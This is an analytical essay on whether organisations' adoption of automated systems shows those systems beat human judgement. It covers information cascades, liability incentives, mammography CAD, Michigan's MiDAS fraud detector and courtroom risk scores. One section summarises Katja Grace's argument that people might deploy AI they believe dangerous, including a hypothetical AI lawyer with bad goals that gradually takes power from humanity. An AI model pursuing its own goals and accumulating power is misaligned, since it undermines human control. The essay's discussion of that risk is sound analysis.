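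Now suppose the hospitals decide one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did but not their test results. The first two test the program and adopt it. The third can work out that both tests were favourable, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1. If its own test is unfavourable, it divides those odds by 1.5, which still leaves 1.5 to 1 in favour, so it should adopt the program whatever its test shows. The fourth hospital knows this, so it learns nothing from the third one's decision and is in the same position, as are the other six. An outsider sees ten adoptions, but they contain the evidence of only two tests, so the probability is 69%, not 98%.

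Economists call this an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the term, and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model of herd behaviour the same year. In these models, each adopter acts sensibly on the information it has, without any wish to conform, but the group still leaves most of its information unused.

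The 69% figure holds only if both of the first two hospitals followed their own tests. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a second decision-maker whose test contradicts the first one's decision faces even odds that adopting is right, and tosses a coin. That makes the second adoption weaker evidence and lowers the probability to about 63%.

In that model, a cascade is almost certain to have started by the time ten hospitals have decided. If each hospital's test is right 60% of the time, the cascade leads to the wrong choice about 37% of the time, which is barely better than the 40% error rate of a hospital that relies only on its own test. If each test is right 90% of the time, about 6% of cascades are wrong.

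Real adopters can also learn from one another's results, which the basic model leaves out. If the hospitals published their tests, a long enough run of bad results would eventually change later hospitals' decisions. But hospitals may also copy one another for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Alchian observed that imitation spares people from making their own decisions, which become "inexcusable" if they turn out wrong. Even a manager with good evidence against a system may buy it if everybody else has, because the mistake would be easier to forgive.

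Unanimous adoption can be a sign of copying. If the program is better and ten hospitals each decide by an independent test that is right 60% of the time, usually about six will adopt it, and all ten will only 0.6% of the time. When every hospital in a region has the same program, either their tests were much more accurate than 60% or some hospitals followed the others.

A count of adopters also leaves out the organisations that tried the system and rejected it. If 25 hospitals tested the program independently and only ten adopted it, the probability that it is better falls to about 12%. A supplier's list of customers would show only the ten. Alchian gave a similar warning about firms that have lasted a hundred years, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are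 level again. After ten years, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing, which would look remarkable to someone who didn't know how many had started.

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, good new evidence can overturn it. Suppose a public trial with a 90% chance of being right finds that the program is worse than the staff. If ten hospitals had adopted the program independently, the probability that the program is better would fall only from 98% to about 86%. If eight of them had copied the first two, it would fall from 69% to 20%.

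## Whether adopters choose for safety: payment, cost and liability

An adopter can know that a system does more harm than the staff it replaces and still gain by using it, if other people bear most of the harm. Harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker is called an externality. The larger it is, the less reason to believe the first premise, that adopters choose systems for the outcome in question.

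Suppose an organisation cares only about the money it saves and the harm it has to pay for. It gains from switching to an automated system when:

> S > w × H × (a − h)

S is the saving on each case, H is the cost of one harm, and w is the share of that cost the adopter bears. The automated system causes harm at rate a, and the people it would replace cause harm at rate h.

Suppose an automated system saves its adopter $2 a case, each harm costs $10,000, and the staff it replaces cause 5 harms per 1,000 cases. An adopter that bears a tenth of the cost of each harm gains from any system that causes fewer than 7 harms per 1,000 cases. A system at that limit adds 2 harms per 1,000 cases, or $20 of harm per case. The adopter pays $2 of this, which cancels its saving, and other people pay the remaining $18. If the adopter bore only 1% of the cost, it would accept up to 25 harms per 1,000 cases,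 five times as many as its staff cause.

An adopter that bears the whole cost accepts up to 5.2 per 1,000. It may therefore still reasonably choose a system slightly worse than people, because the saving is larger than the cost of the extra harm. Making adopters pay for all the harm they cause prevents the worst choices, but it doesn't guarantee that the systems they adopt are better than people.

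If the system instead costs $2 a case more than the staff, the adopter that bears a tenth of the harm gains only if the system causes fewer than 3 harms per 1,000 cases, and the one that bears all of it gains only if the system causes fewer than 4.8. Adoption of an expensive system is therefore better evidence of safety than adoption of a cheap one, as long as the adopter knows the harm rates and gains nothing else from switching.

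Conscience and reputation can count as part of w. A commander who cares about civilians behaves as if the army bore more of the loss from their deaths than it does. Bogosian's army has a high w for its own soldiers and a lower one for strangers.

### Knowingly deploying a dangerous system

Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that people might well deploy an AI system they believed could wipe out humanity. The situation she describes is an extreme case of the inequality, with an enormous H and a very small w.

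In her first example, a client can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that the AI lawyer has bad goals of its own, and that paying such systems gradually takes power away from humanity. Although the client cares about this, one purchase adds very little to the problem, nearly all the damage falls on other people, and the AI lawyer is $9,900 cheaper.

Her second example is someone who must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is the one that threatens humanity, and values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. A 1% chance of losing something worth ten careers is equivalent to losing a tenth of a career. If calling off the project would damage their career more than that, they will deploy the model.

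Competition makes refusing even less attractive. If there is a 90% chance that someone else will deploy an equally dangerous system, refusing prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. Everyone can reason this way, and together they may cause a disaster that none of them would have caused if the decision had been theirs alone.

The argument is weaker for disasters that are likely and close, because the person who deploys the system would die too. Grace's examples avoid this problem because they involve risks that are small, gradual or far away. She expects many AI risks to take decades to play out, and she points out that people usually care less about future strangers than about themselves. She offers no data on how often people have knowingly taken such risks. Her argument still shows that the adoption inference can fail even when the adopter has measured everything correctly.

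### Mammograms and Medicare

In computer-aided detection (CAD), a program marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether the woman needs more tests. The human baseline is therefore a radiologist who reads the X-ray without the program.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, after promising studies on selected sets of mammograms. In 2001, American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms. Congress voted that year to make Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans, pay for CAD, and Medicare increased the payment in 2002. AuntMinnie's *Study finds rapid growth in mammo CAD utilization* reports that radiologists used CAD for 39% of Medicare's screening mammograms in 2004 and 74% in 2008. Radiologists did not have to use CAD, whereas some American laws require courts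 to consult risk scores.

In 2008, Medicare paid $16.50 for each use of computer-aided detection (CAD), so a clinic that used it on 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year could bill $165,000. Yee's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (2011) quotes an editorial in which the biostatistician Donald Berry listed this payment among the reasons for CAD's popularity. Like the payment, other reasons for using CAD did not depend on whether it found more cancers. Manufacturers built it into digital mammography equipment, radiologists found its marks comforting, and a radiologist accused of missing a cancer might be able to cite the marks, or their absence, as a defence.

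In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice. They collected 429,345 screening mammograms of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002, and used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. Seven facilities installed CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare their results before and after installation, and with those of the 36 facilities that never installed it.

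After the seven facilities installed CAD, the percentage of women without cancer whose mammograms the radiologist cleared (specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by about 20%. The percentage of women with cancer whose mammograms the radiologist flagged (sensitivity) rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could easily have been chance. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

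The researchers also calculated a score that combines both measures, in which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. After adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the score was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. One likely reason for the lower score with CAD is that the program made nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer, and the radiologist had to dismiss almost all of them.

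The 2007 results alarmed radiologists and manufacturers, and insurers threatened to cut their payments for CAD, according to Yee's 2008 article *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. The article reported a rebuttal by Matthew Gromet, who found that CAD improved sensitivity and led to only slightly more recalls for further tests. Fenton's group then repeated its work on 1.6 million mammograms from 90 facilities, 25 of which had adopted CAD. Yee reported in 2011 that false alarms typically rose from 8% to 9% with CAD, and that radiologists did not find cancers at an earlier stage. Fenton said that most of the favourable studies were small, and suggested that radiologists in ordinary practice might not use the program as strictly as those in a study.

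The next large study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), covered only digital mammograms. Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues examined 625,625 exams of 323,973 women from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had read 495,818 of the exams with CAD and 129,807 without it. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read exams both ways, usually because they worked at several facilities and only some of these had CAD. Comparing the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD removes the possibility that a difference arose because better radiologists preferred one method.

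| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after installing CAD, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All digital exams, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 radiologists who read both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

Across all the exams, the differences in sensitivity and specificity were small enough to be due to chance, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 exams with or without CAD. With CAD they found more ductal carcinoma in situ, which is abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts (1.2 cases per 1,000 exams, against 0.9 without it). Some of these cases would never become dangerous, so it's hard to say how much good the extra detections did.

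The 107 radiologists missed about six more cancers in every hundred when they used CAD. In earlier research, radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality if the program had left it unmarked, which could explain the difference. But that difference comes from a subgroup analysis, and the upper end of its confidence interval was close to no difference. The researchers also did not assign exams to CAD at random, so the exams read with it may have been harder. Lehman and colleagues concluded in their abstract only that CAD does not improve accuracy.

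Digital images, being clearer than film, may have left CAD with fewer overlooked cancers to find, masking a real benefit. That could explain the 2015 result, because every exam in that study was digital. It doesn't explain the 2007 result, which came mostly from film, where the benefit should have been easier to see. It also gives little support to the adoption inference. By 2012, radiologists read 83% of screening mammograms in the same group of registries digitally and with CAD, and a benefit limited to film would not have helped those women.

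CAD may have had advantages other than accuracy, such as shortening the search for faint specks of calcium, and clinics may have bought it partly for that reason. A scoping review, *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, lists saved time among the incentives, along with profit and the hope of finding more cancers. It also reports that private offices used CAD for 81% of their screening mammograms, compared with 70% at hospitals. This difference is consistent with payment influencing use, but private offices may also have differed from hospitals in other ways.

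Use of CAD grew quickly after Medicare raised the payment, but it is hard to tell how much of the growth the payment caused, because digital equipment was spreading in the same years and there was no comparable group of clinics that went unpaid. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Fenton attributed the rapid growth to both Medicare's payment and radiologists' legitimate concern about missing cancers. No single clinic could have checked whether CAD helped it miss fewer cancers. At about four cancers per 1,000 exams, a clinic that reads 10,000 exams a year sees roughly 40, and Fenton's group estimated that a reliable comparison of sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

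So the early purchases may have been honest mistakes caused by poor measurement. Later use is harder to explain this way, because it stayed high even as negative results appeared in 2007, 2011 and 2015. Radiology Business reported that 91.4% of digital facilities used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. The inequality helps to explain this. The payment made S positive even if the program saved no work, while patients and insurers bore most of the cost of false alarms. A facility might even earn money from the extra tests.

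In a commentary on the 2015 study, Fenton called on Congress to withdraw the Medicare benefit for CAD. Lehman told Yee (2015), in *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, that CAD was "a story of getting ahead of ourselves". The researchers estimated that it was costing the United States more than $400 million a year. According to a notice from the insurer EmblemHealth (2016), new billing codes combined CAD with the mammogram from 1 January 2017, so clinics could no longer bill separately for it. The facility survey stopped in 2016, so it can't show whether clinics would have kept CAD without the extra fee.

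These findings about the older software don't predict the performance of the newer AI programs, one of which the Swedish MASAI trial later tested.

### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency saved on wages by automating, and it also collected money from the people its system accused. In October 2013, the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $44.4 million and replaced a mainframe system about 30 years old. According to Charette's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, the aims were to pay only people who were entitled to benefits, handle claims faster, and cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. A University of Michigan explainer (2024) says the state also wanted to raise revenue.

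The agency soon declared MiDAS a success. It was finished on time and under budget, and the number of people suspected of fraud was five times the previous average. If those suspicions had been correct, the system would have been much better than the staff at catching fraud.

Michigan fined people four times the amount it said they had obtained by fraud, the highest such penalty in the country, and also required them to repay that amount. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. According to the Wisconsin Law Review, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

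Most of the fraud accusations were wrong. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these, or about 34,000. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

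The 85% error rate is better than the 93% that many accounts give, because it covers all the unappealed cases that the computer decided alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the 93% figure before the agency had finished its review, when it had covered only some of the cases.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The program had therefore often identified an incorrect payment but wrongly classified it as fraud, which requires intent. In some other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person had not earned them in the weeks when they claimed benefits.

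The computer had selected the cases behind the 44% figure, and investigators may have received the more doubtful or the clearer ones, so the figure isn't a human baseline. The review gives no error rate for the fraud findings staff made before MiDAS. It reports that judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, but people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and some appeals bring in new facts. The exact gap between the program and the staff is therefore unknown. Still, findings an investigator had looked at held up far more often than those the computer made alone, and it would be surprising if the old staff had been wrong in 85% of their findings.

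In the inequality, w was at first *negative* for the agency, because it gained from false accusations. Suppose an adopter receives $1,000 each time a system does $10,000 of damage to somebody. If the harm rate rises from 5 to 50 per 1,000 cases, the adopter earns an extra $45 per case, on top of whatever it saves in wages. A buyer that looks only at its accounts will then prefer the worse system, because it is more profitable.

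This doesn't prove that Michigan wanted to accuse innocent people. The agency had a legitimate reason to look for fraud and may have believed it was finding some. But the money gave it little reason to check its accusations. Charette writes that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings even while 64% of the fraud claims were under review or being overturned on appeal.

The agency eventually had to pay. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, and that only trained staff now made those decisions. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A state appeals court had dismissed a lawsuit in July 2017 because the claimants had missed a deadline, and the $20 million settlement with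 the people the agency had accused came only in 2024. A cost that may come a decade later, or never, has little influence on a manager choosing software now.

Charette also describes a case in which the government itself bore the cost of the errors. The US Veterans Administration automated its disability ratings to save paperwork and staff costs, and the system awarded veterans considerably more than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings and left most of the errors uncorrected. An adopter with a high w has a reason to look for mistakes, but it won't necessarily find them.

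### Who pays for a mistake

Courts can make adopters bear more of the harm they cause, and w would be 1 if every victim sued and won. American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. In the first example, the adopter with w at a tenth chose a system that saved $2 a case and caused up to $20 of extra harm. Keeping the staff would have prevented that harm for $2 a case, so a court that knew the harm rates could find the adopter negligent.

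Depending on the rules, liability can push adopters towards a machine whether or not it outperforms people, or away from one that does. Most of what follows is legal argument, and nobody cited here has measured how much liability changes the number of systems in use.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once a program is demonstrably better than doctors at a type of diagnosis, malpractice law will require hospitals to use it. A hospital that relied on doctors alone would fall below the expected standard of care and could lose a lawsuit over a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who overruled the program, even with good reasons, would also take a serious legal risk.

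Doctors may want a program for legal protection before there is proof that it outperforms them. This pressure would support the adoption inference if courts waited for that proof, because hospitals would then be adopting programs that had already outperformed their doctors. Berry thought that CAD marks might be an effective defence against malpractice suits, although the studies had not shown that CAD helped. He was suggesting a motive and had not counted cases in which the defence worked.

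Froomkin and colleagues also worry that if doctors stop making their own diagnoses after a program outperforms them, hospitals will have fewer human decisions to compare with the program's, and the data used to train later programs will increasingly come from machines. A program could then become worse than doctors used to be without anybody noticing, and its continued use would show only that it had once been better. To prevent this, they propose that the law require meaningful participation by a doctor, which they accept would be expensive.

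A human participant can also protect the adopter from blame. Under supervisory control, a machine acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a crash as the front of a car absorbs the impact. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver had been streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

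The driver's inattention was a failure, but a predictable one, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Htin also cites a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, in which every participant ignored a clearly marked safe exit and followed a robot towards a blocked one, even though the robot had already malfunctioned in front of them.

If the company in the first example would normally bear a fifth of the cost of each harm, it would accept a system with up to 6 harms per 1,000. If it can shift half of its share onto a supervisor, it will accept up to 7. The Uber case is a single example, so it doesn't show how often companies manage this. Uber did pay a settlement, and outsiders can't tell whether the prospect of blaming the driver affected its decision to put the car on the road.

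Fear of lawsuits can also keep a better system out of use, especially if the law treats machines' errors more harshly than people's. The inequality has to change slightly to show this, because the adopter may bear different shares of the two kinds of harm:

> S > H × (m × a − p × h)

Let m be the adopter's share of the cost when the machine causes a harm, and p its share when a person does. The saving is still $2, a harm still costs $10,000, and the staff still cause 5 harms per 1,000. If the adopter pays for all of the machine's harms but only a tenth of its staff's (m = 1, p = 0.1), it gains from switching only if the machine causes fewer than 0.7 harms per 1,000. It would reject a machine that causes 1 per 1,000, even though its staff cause five times as many. If the shares were reversed (m = 0.1, p = 1), it would accept a machine that causes up to 52 per 1,000, more than ten times the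 human rate.

Whether adoption is evidence of safety therefore depends on the legal rules. If the rules are stricter for machines than for people, a company that deploys a machine has probably satisfied itself that the machine is much safer than its staff, but if they are looser, the company could deploy one that is far more dangerous.

Htin warns that strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, would heavily discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development. The example suggests that the danger comes more from unequal treatment than from strictness. If the adopter paid in full for both kinds of harm, its limit would be 5.2 per 1,000, and it would accept every machine that was safer than its staff and no more expensive. Open-source developers are a harder case because they give their software away and receive almost none of the savings.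 Liability for even a small share of the harm could persuade them to withhold a system that would have made everyone else safer. Htin gives no example of a safer system that fear of lawsuits kept off the market.

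## Whether adopters can tell: risk scores in the courts

Courts are a hard test of the second premise, that adopters can tell which option does better. When a court jails a defendant until trial, it can't check whether that person would have come back if released. A clinic that clears a woman's mammogram, by contrast, can check a cancer registry a year later to see whether she had cancer after all.

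### From arrest to recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, set cash bail or order detention. A pretrial risk score is an estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Some judges also use risk scores in sentencing.

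*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid scientists to build it, and dozens of American jurisdictions now give it to judges. Its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Every jurisdiction uses the same formula to convert these into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. Each jurisdiction then turns the scores into a recommendation using its own rules, which reflect local circumstances and values. The judge sees all of this and can ignore it.

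COMPAS, a commercial tool owned by Equivant, needs far more information. Defendants answer 137 questions, such as whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Equivant's formula is proprietary. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it produces a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

Courts adopted risk scores for several reasons. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) write that the tools became a popular part of reforms that often aimed to put fewer people in jail, and that reformers hoped they would make decisions more uniform. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that judges do differ widely in how they treat the same type of defendant. In Kentucky, a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision.

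A score can also protect a judge from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the judge can say that the official recommendation was release. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period in Kentucky when judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. Albright concluded that the recommendations probably worked by reducing the consequences judges faced for mistakes.

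Courts can adopt a risk score because they are required to or because they want protection from blame, regardless of how well it performs. A court that also wanted to know whether the score was better than its judges would have had trouble finding out.

### Selective labels

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those released fail, meaning that they miss court or are arrested again. The failure rate is 15%. The court is considering an algorithm that would also release 700 people. The judge released 600 of these people too, and 70 of them failed. The judge detained the other 100.

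Nobody knows what those 100 would have done. If none of them had failed, the algorithm's failure rate would be 70 out of 700, or 10%. If all of them had, it would be 170 out of 700, or 24%. The algorithm might be much better or much worse than the judge, and the court can't tell which from its records.

The judge also released 100 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 35 of them failed. So the algorithm is better if fewer than 35 would have failed among the 100 people whom the judge detained and it would have released. The judge may have detained some of those people for a good reason that isn't among the algorithm's inputs, such as a threat against a witness. Their low risk ratings, which may lead the algorithm's supporters to expect a figure well below 35, would not reflect that reason.

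Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are missing because a past decision determined which ones could be observed. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated what share of the bail judges in one city did worse than the city's risk score. Their answers ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether they assumed that none or all of the detained defendants would have failed if released.

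Adopting the score and watching the failure rate doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that, after adoption, the judge detains 50 of the 700 people who would previously have been released, and that 15 of the 50 would have failed. The failure rate among released defendants falls from 15% to just under 14%, but the court has also jailed 35 people who would not have failed. The rate falls whenever the extra detainees are riskier than the average person previously released, so almost any score that makes judges harsher will look like a success.

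### COMPAS against untrained people

Julia Dressel, then a computer science student at Dartmouth College, and her adviser Hany Farid noticed that people discussing these tools assumed algorithms predict better than humans. According to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, they looked for research showing this and found none, and Farid asked, "How well do humans do?"

For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and past offences, and the participant guessed whether the defendant would be arrested again within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the COMPAS risk score. Dressel and Farid also report that a simple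 formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy for the humans. Participants learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could improve as they went, whereas judges usually find out much later or never. The descriptions also contained only the most useful facts, which a judge has to pick out from lawyers' statements, reports and the defendant's manner in court.

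Lin and colleagues ran new experiments with 645 participants. Under the original conditions, they got nearly the original result: people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But when the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Only 11% of the defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. Participants kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare these arrests were.

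Predicting that nobody would be arrested would also score 89%, so a fairer test is whether the riskiest people rank highest. Lin and colleagues tried this with a different tool, the LSI-R, in a state where 9% of people went back to prison. When participants had fuller descriptions and no feedback, the half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% expected by chance. The half the LSI-R rated riskiest contained 74%.

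So under conditions closer to a real court's, the scores predicted clearly better than untrained people. But the relevant comparison is with judges, who have more training and experience than online volunteers. The experiments also left out everyone the courts had kept locked up. This avoided selective labels, but it excluded the people a judge and an algorithm are most likely to disagree about.

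### Replacing New York's judges on paper

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges on records of about 750,000 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. It used differences in leniency among judges to deal with selective labels.

Suppose a rota gives two judges similar cases. The lenient judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of them fail. The strict judge releases 700, and 105 fail, which is 15%. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 800 and let the algorithm detain the 100 it considers riskiest. If 52 of those 100 failed, then 84 of the remaining 700 did, or 12%. The algorithm therefore has a lower failure rate than the strict judge at the same release rate. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge released all 800. The method can't show what would happen if the algorithm released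 people whom even the lenient judge detained.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. These large effects are the best-known argument for risk scores. But the researchers had built the algorithm themselves, and New York's judges weren't using it. The study shows how good a score could be. A county that adopts the PSA or COMPAS gets a different formula, and its judges can overrule it.

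The judges may have looked worse only because they had other goals. A judge might be lenient towards teenagers on principle and accept that more of them will miss court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) tested this possibility on the same records. For each of the 25 busiest judges, it checked whether any combination of preferences and private information could make the judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. For at least 20% of the judges, none could. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

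The test counts a judge as mistaken only if nothing else could explain the decisions, so the other judges may have made mistakes too. It relies on an assumption about which facts judges may care about for their own sake. If judges also cared about family circumstances, for example, and these were not in the records, the test could count a preference as an error. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several assumptions and got similar results, but they warn that New York changed its bail laws substantially in 2019.

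### Kentucky's mandate

In the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. The rise was larger among people with low or moderate scores, as the reformers had intended. The Intercept (2020) took these figures from a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson. Her study found only a small increase in the number of people who got out of jail before trial, partly because many defendants had already been getting out by paying bail.

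Even the change in bail decisions faded, and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of it had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Risk scores also had an uneven influence in Virginia, which uses them in sentencing and whose tool other states have treated as a model. *Judging Risk* found that judges there varied greatly in how they used the tool and disagreed about whether they should use it.

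In 2016, judges across Kentucky still received a risk score but followed it less than before. A mandate keeps a system in place whatever its users think of it, so the score's statewide use did not show that it was working.

We can't tell from the drift whether Kentucky's judges were right to ignore the score. They were right if they predicted better than the score did, but if they predicted worse, they lost most of its benefit.

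### Judges who overrule the score

Angelova and colleagues studied this question in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial score. They examined a version that judges used from 2016 to early 2020. Local law allowed the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which makes it easier to define a good decision.

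A judge can overrule a score because they view the defendant differently or because they prefer to release more people. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 70% with the lowest scores. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, they estimated outcomes for defendants the judge had detained by extrapolating from the results of more lenient judges.

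At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than following the score would have, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score. Nearly 70% of them would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% beat the score. Their experience and political affiliations were similar to their colleagues', but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, which the score left out. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

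This is the strongest evidence for a score that courts were actually using. It depends on the extrapolation being roughly right, though the researchers tried several versions and got similar answers. The city chose to give judges the score, and the study found that they did worse than the score alone would have. Because all the city's judges had the score, the study can't show whether they decided better with it than they would have without it.

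Judges who follow a risk score more often do not necessarily get better results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, which suggests that they were protecting themselves rather than learning to trust the score.

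### The trial in Dane County

Researchers can test whether a score improves judges' decisions by providing it in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on such a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, described the trial as the first real-world experiment of its kind. The report appeared nine years after Kentucky's mandate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, still describes the trial as the first.

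Random assignment also solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 595 behave and 105 fail. In another 1,000 cases with the score, they release 720, of whom 620 behave and 100 fail. Random assignment should give each group about the same number of people who would behave if released, so the judges with the score must have wrongly detained about 25 fewer of them. They also wrongly released 5 fewer people who failed, for a total of about 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases, although nobody knows how many mistakes either group made in total.

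*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 first arrests from the trial. In Dane County, a judge either releases a defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The researchers counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would have behaved on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person misbehaved.

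Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% without it. But their error rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime. They also set cash bail about as often as before, in roughly a quarter of cases.

The trial had no group of cases in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. The range was narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges, especially for non-white defendants. It would also have made more mistakes overall about violent crime. When the researchers gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide, it was also harsher than the judges.

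The result on violent crime is weaker evidence about the PSA's predictions than it seems, because the PSA recommends cash bail so often that it would lose by this measure however well it ranked defendants. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and only about 5% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. If 5% is the true risk, following the PSA would mean setting cash bail unnecessarily for at least 31 of every 100 defendants, even if it ranked everybody perfectly. The judges set cash bail in 25% of cases, so they could make at most 30 mistakes per 100, including cases where they should have set cash bail and didn't.

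Ben-Michael and colleagues partly dealt with this by varying how much each kind of mistake counted. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better than the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a wrong release. For violent crime, 0.35 times as much was enough. Below those values the results were unclear. Even when one kind of mistake counted a hundred times as much as the other, the PSA alone was never clearly better.

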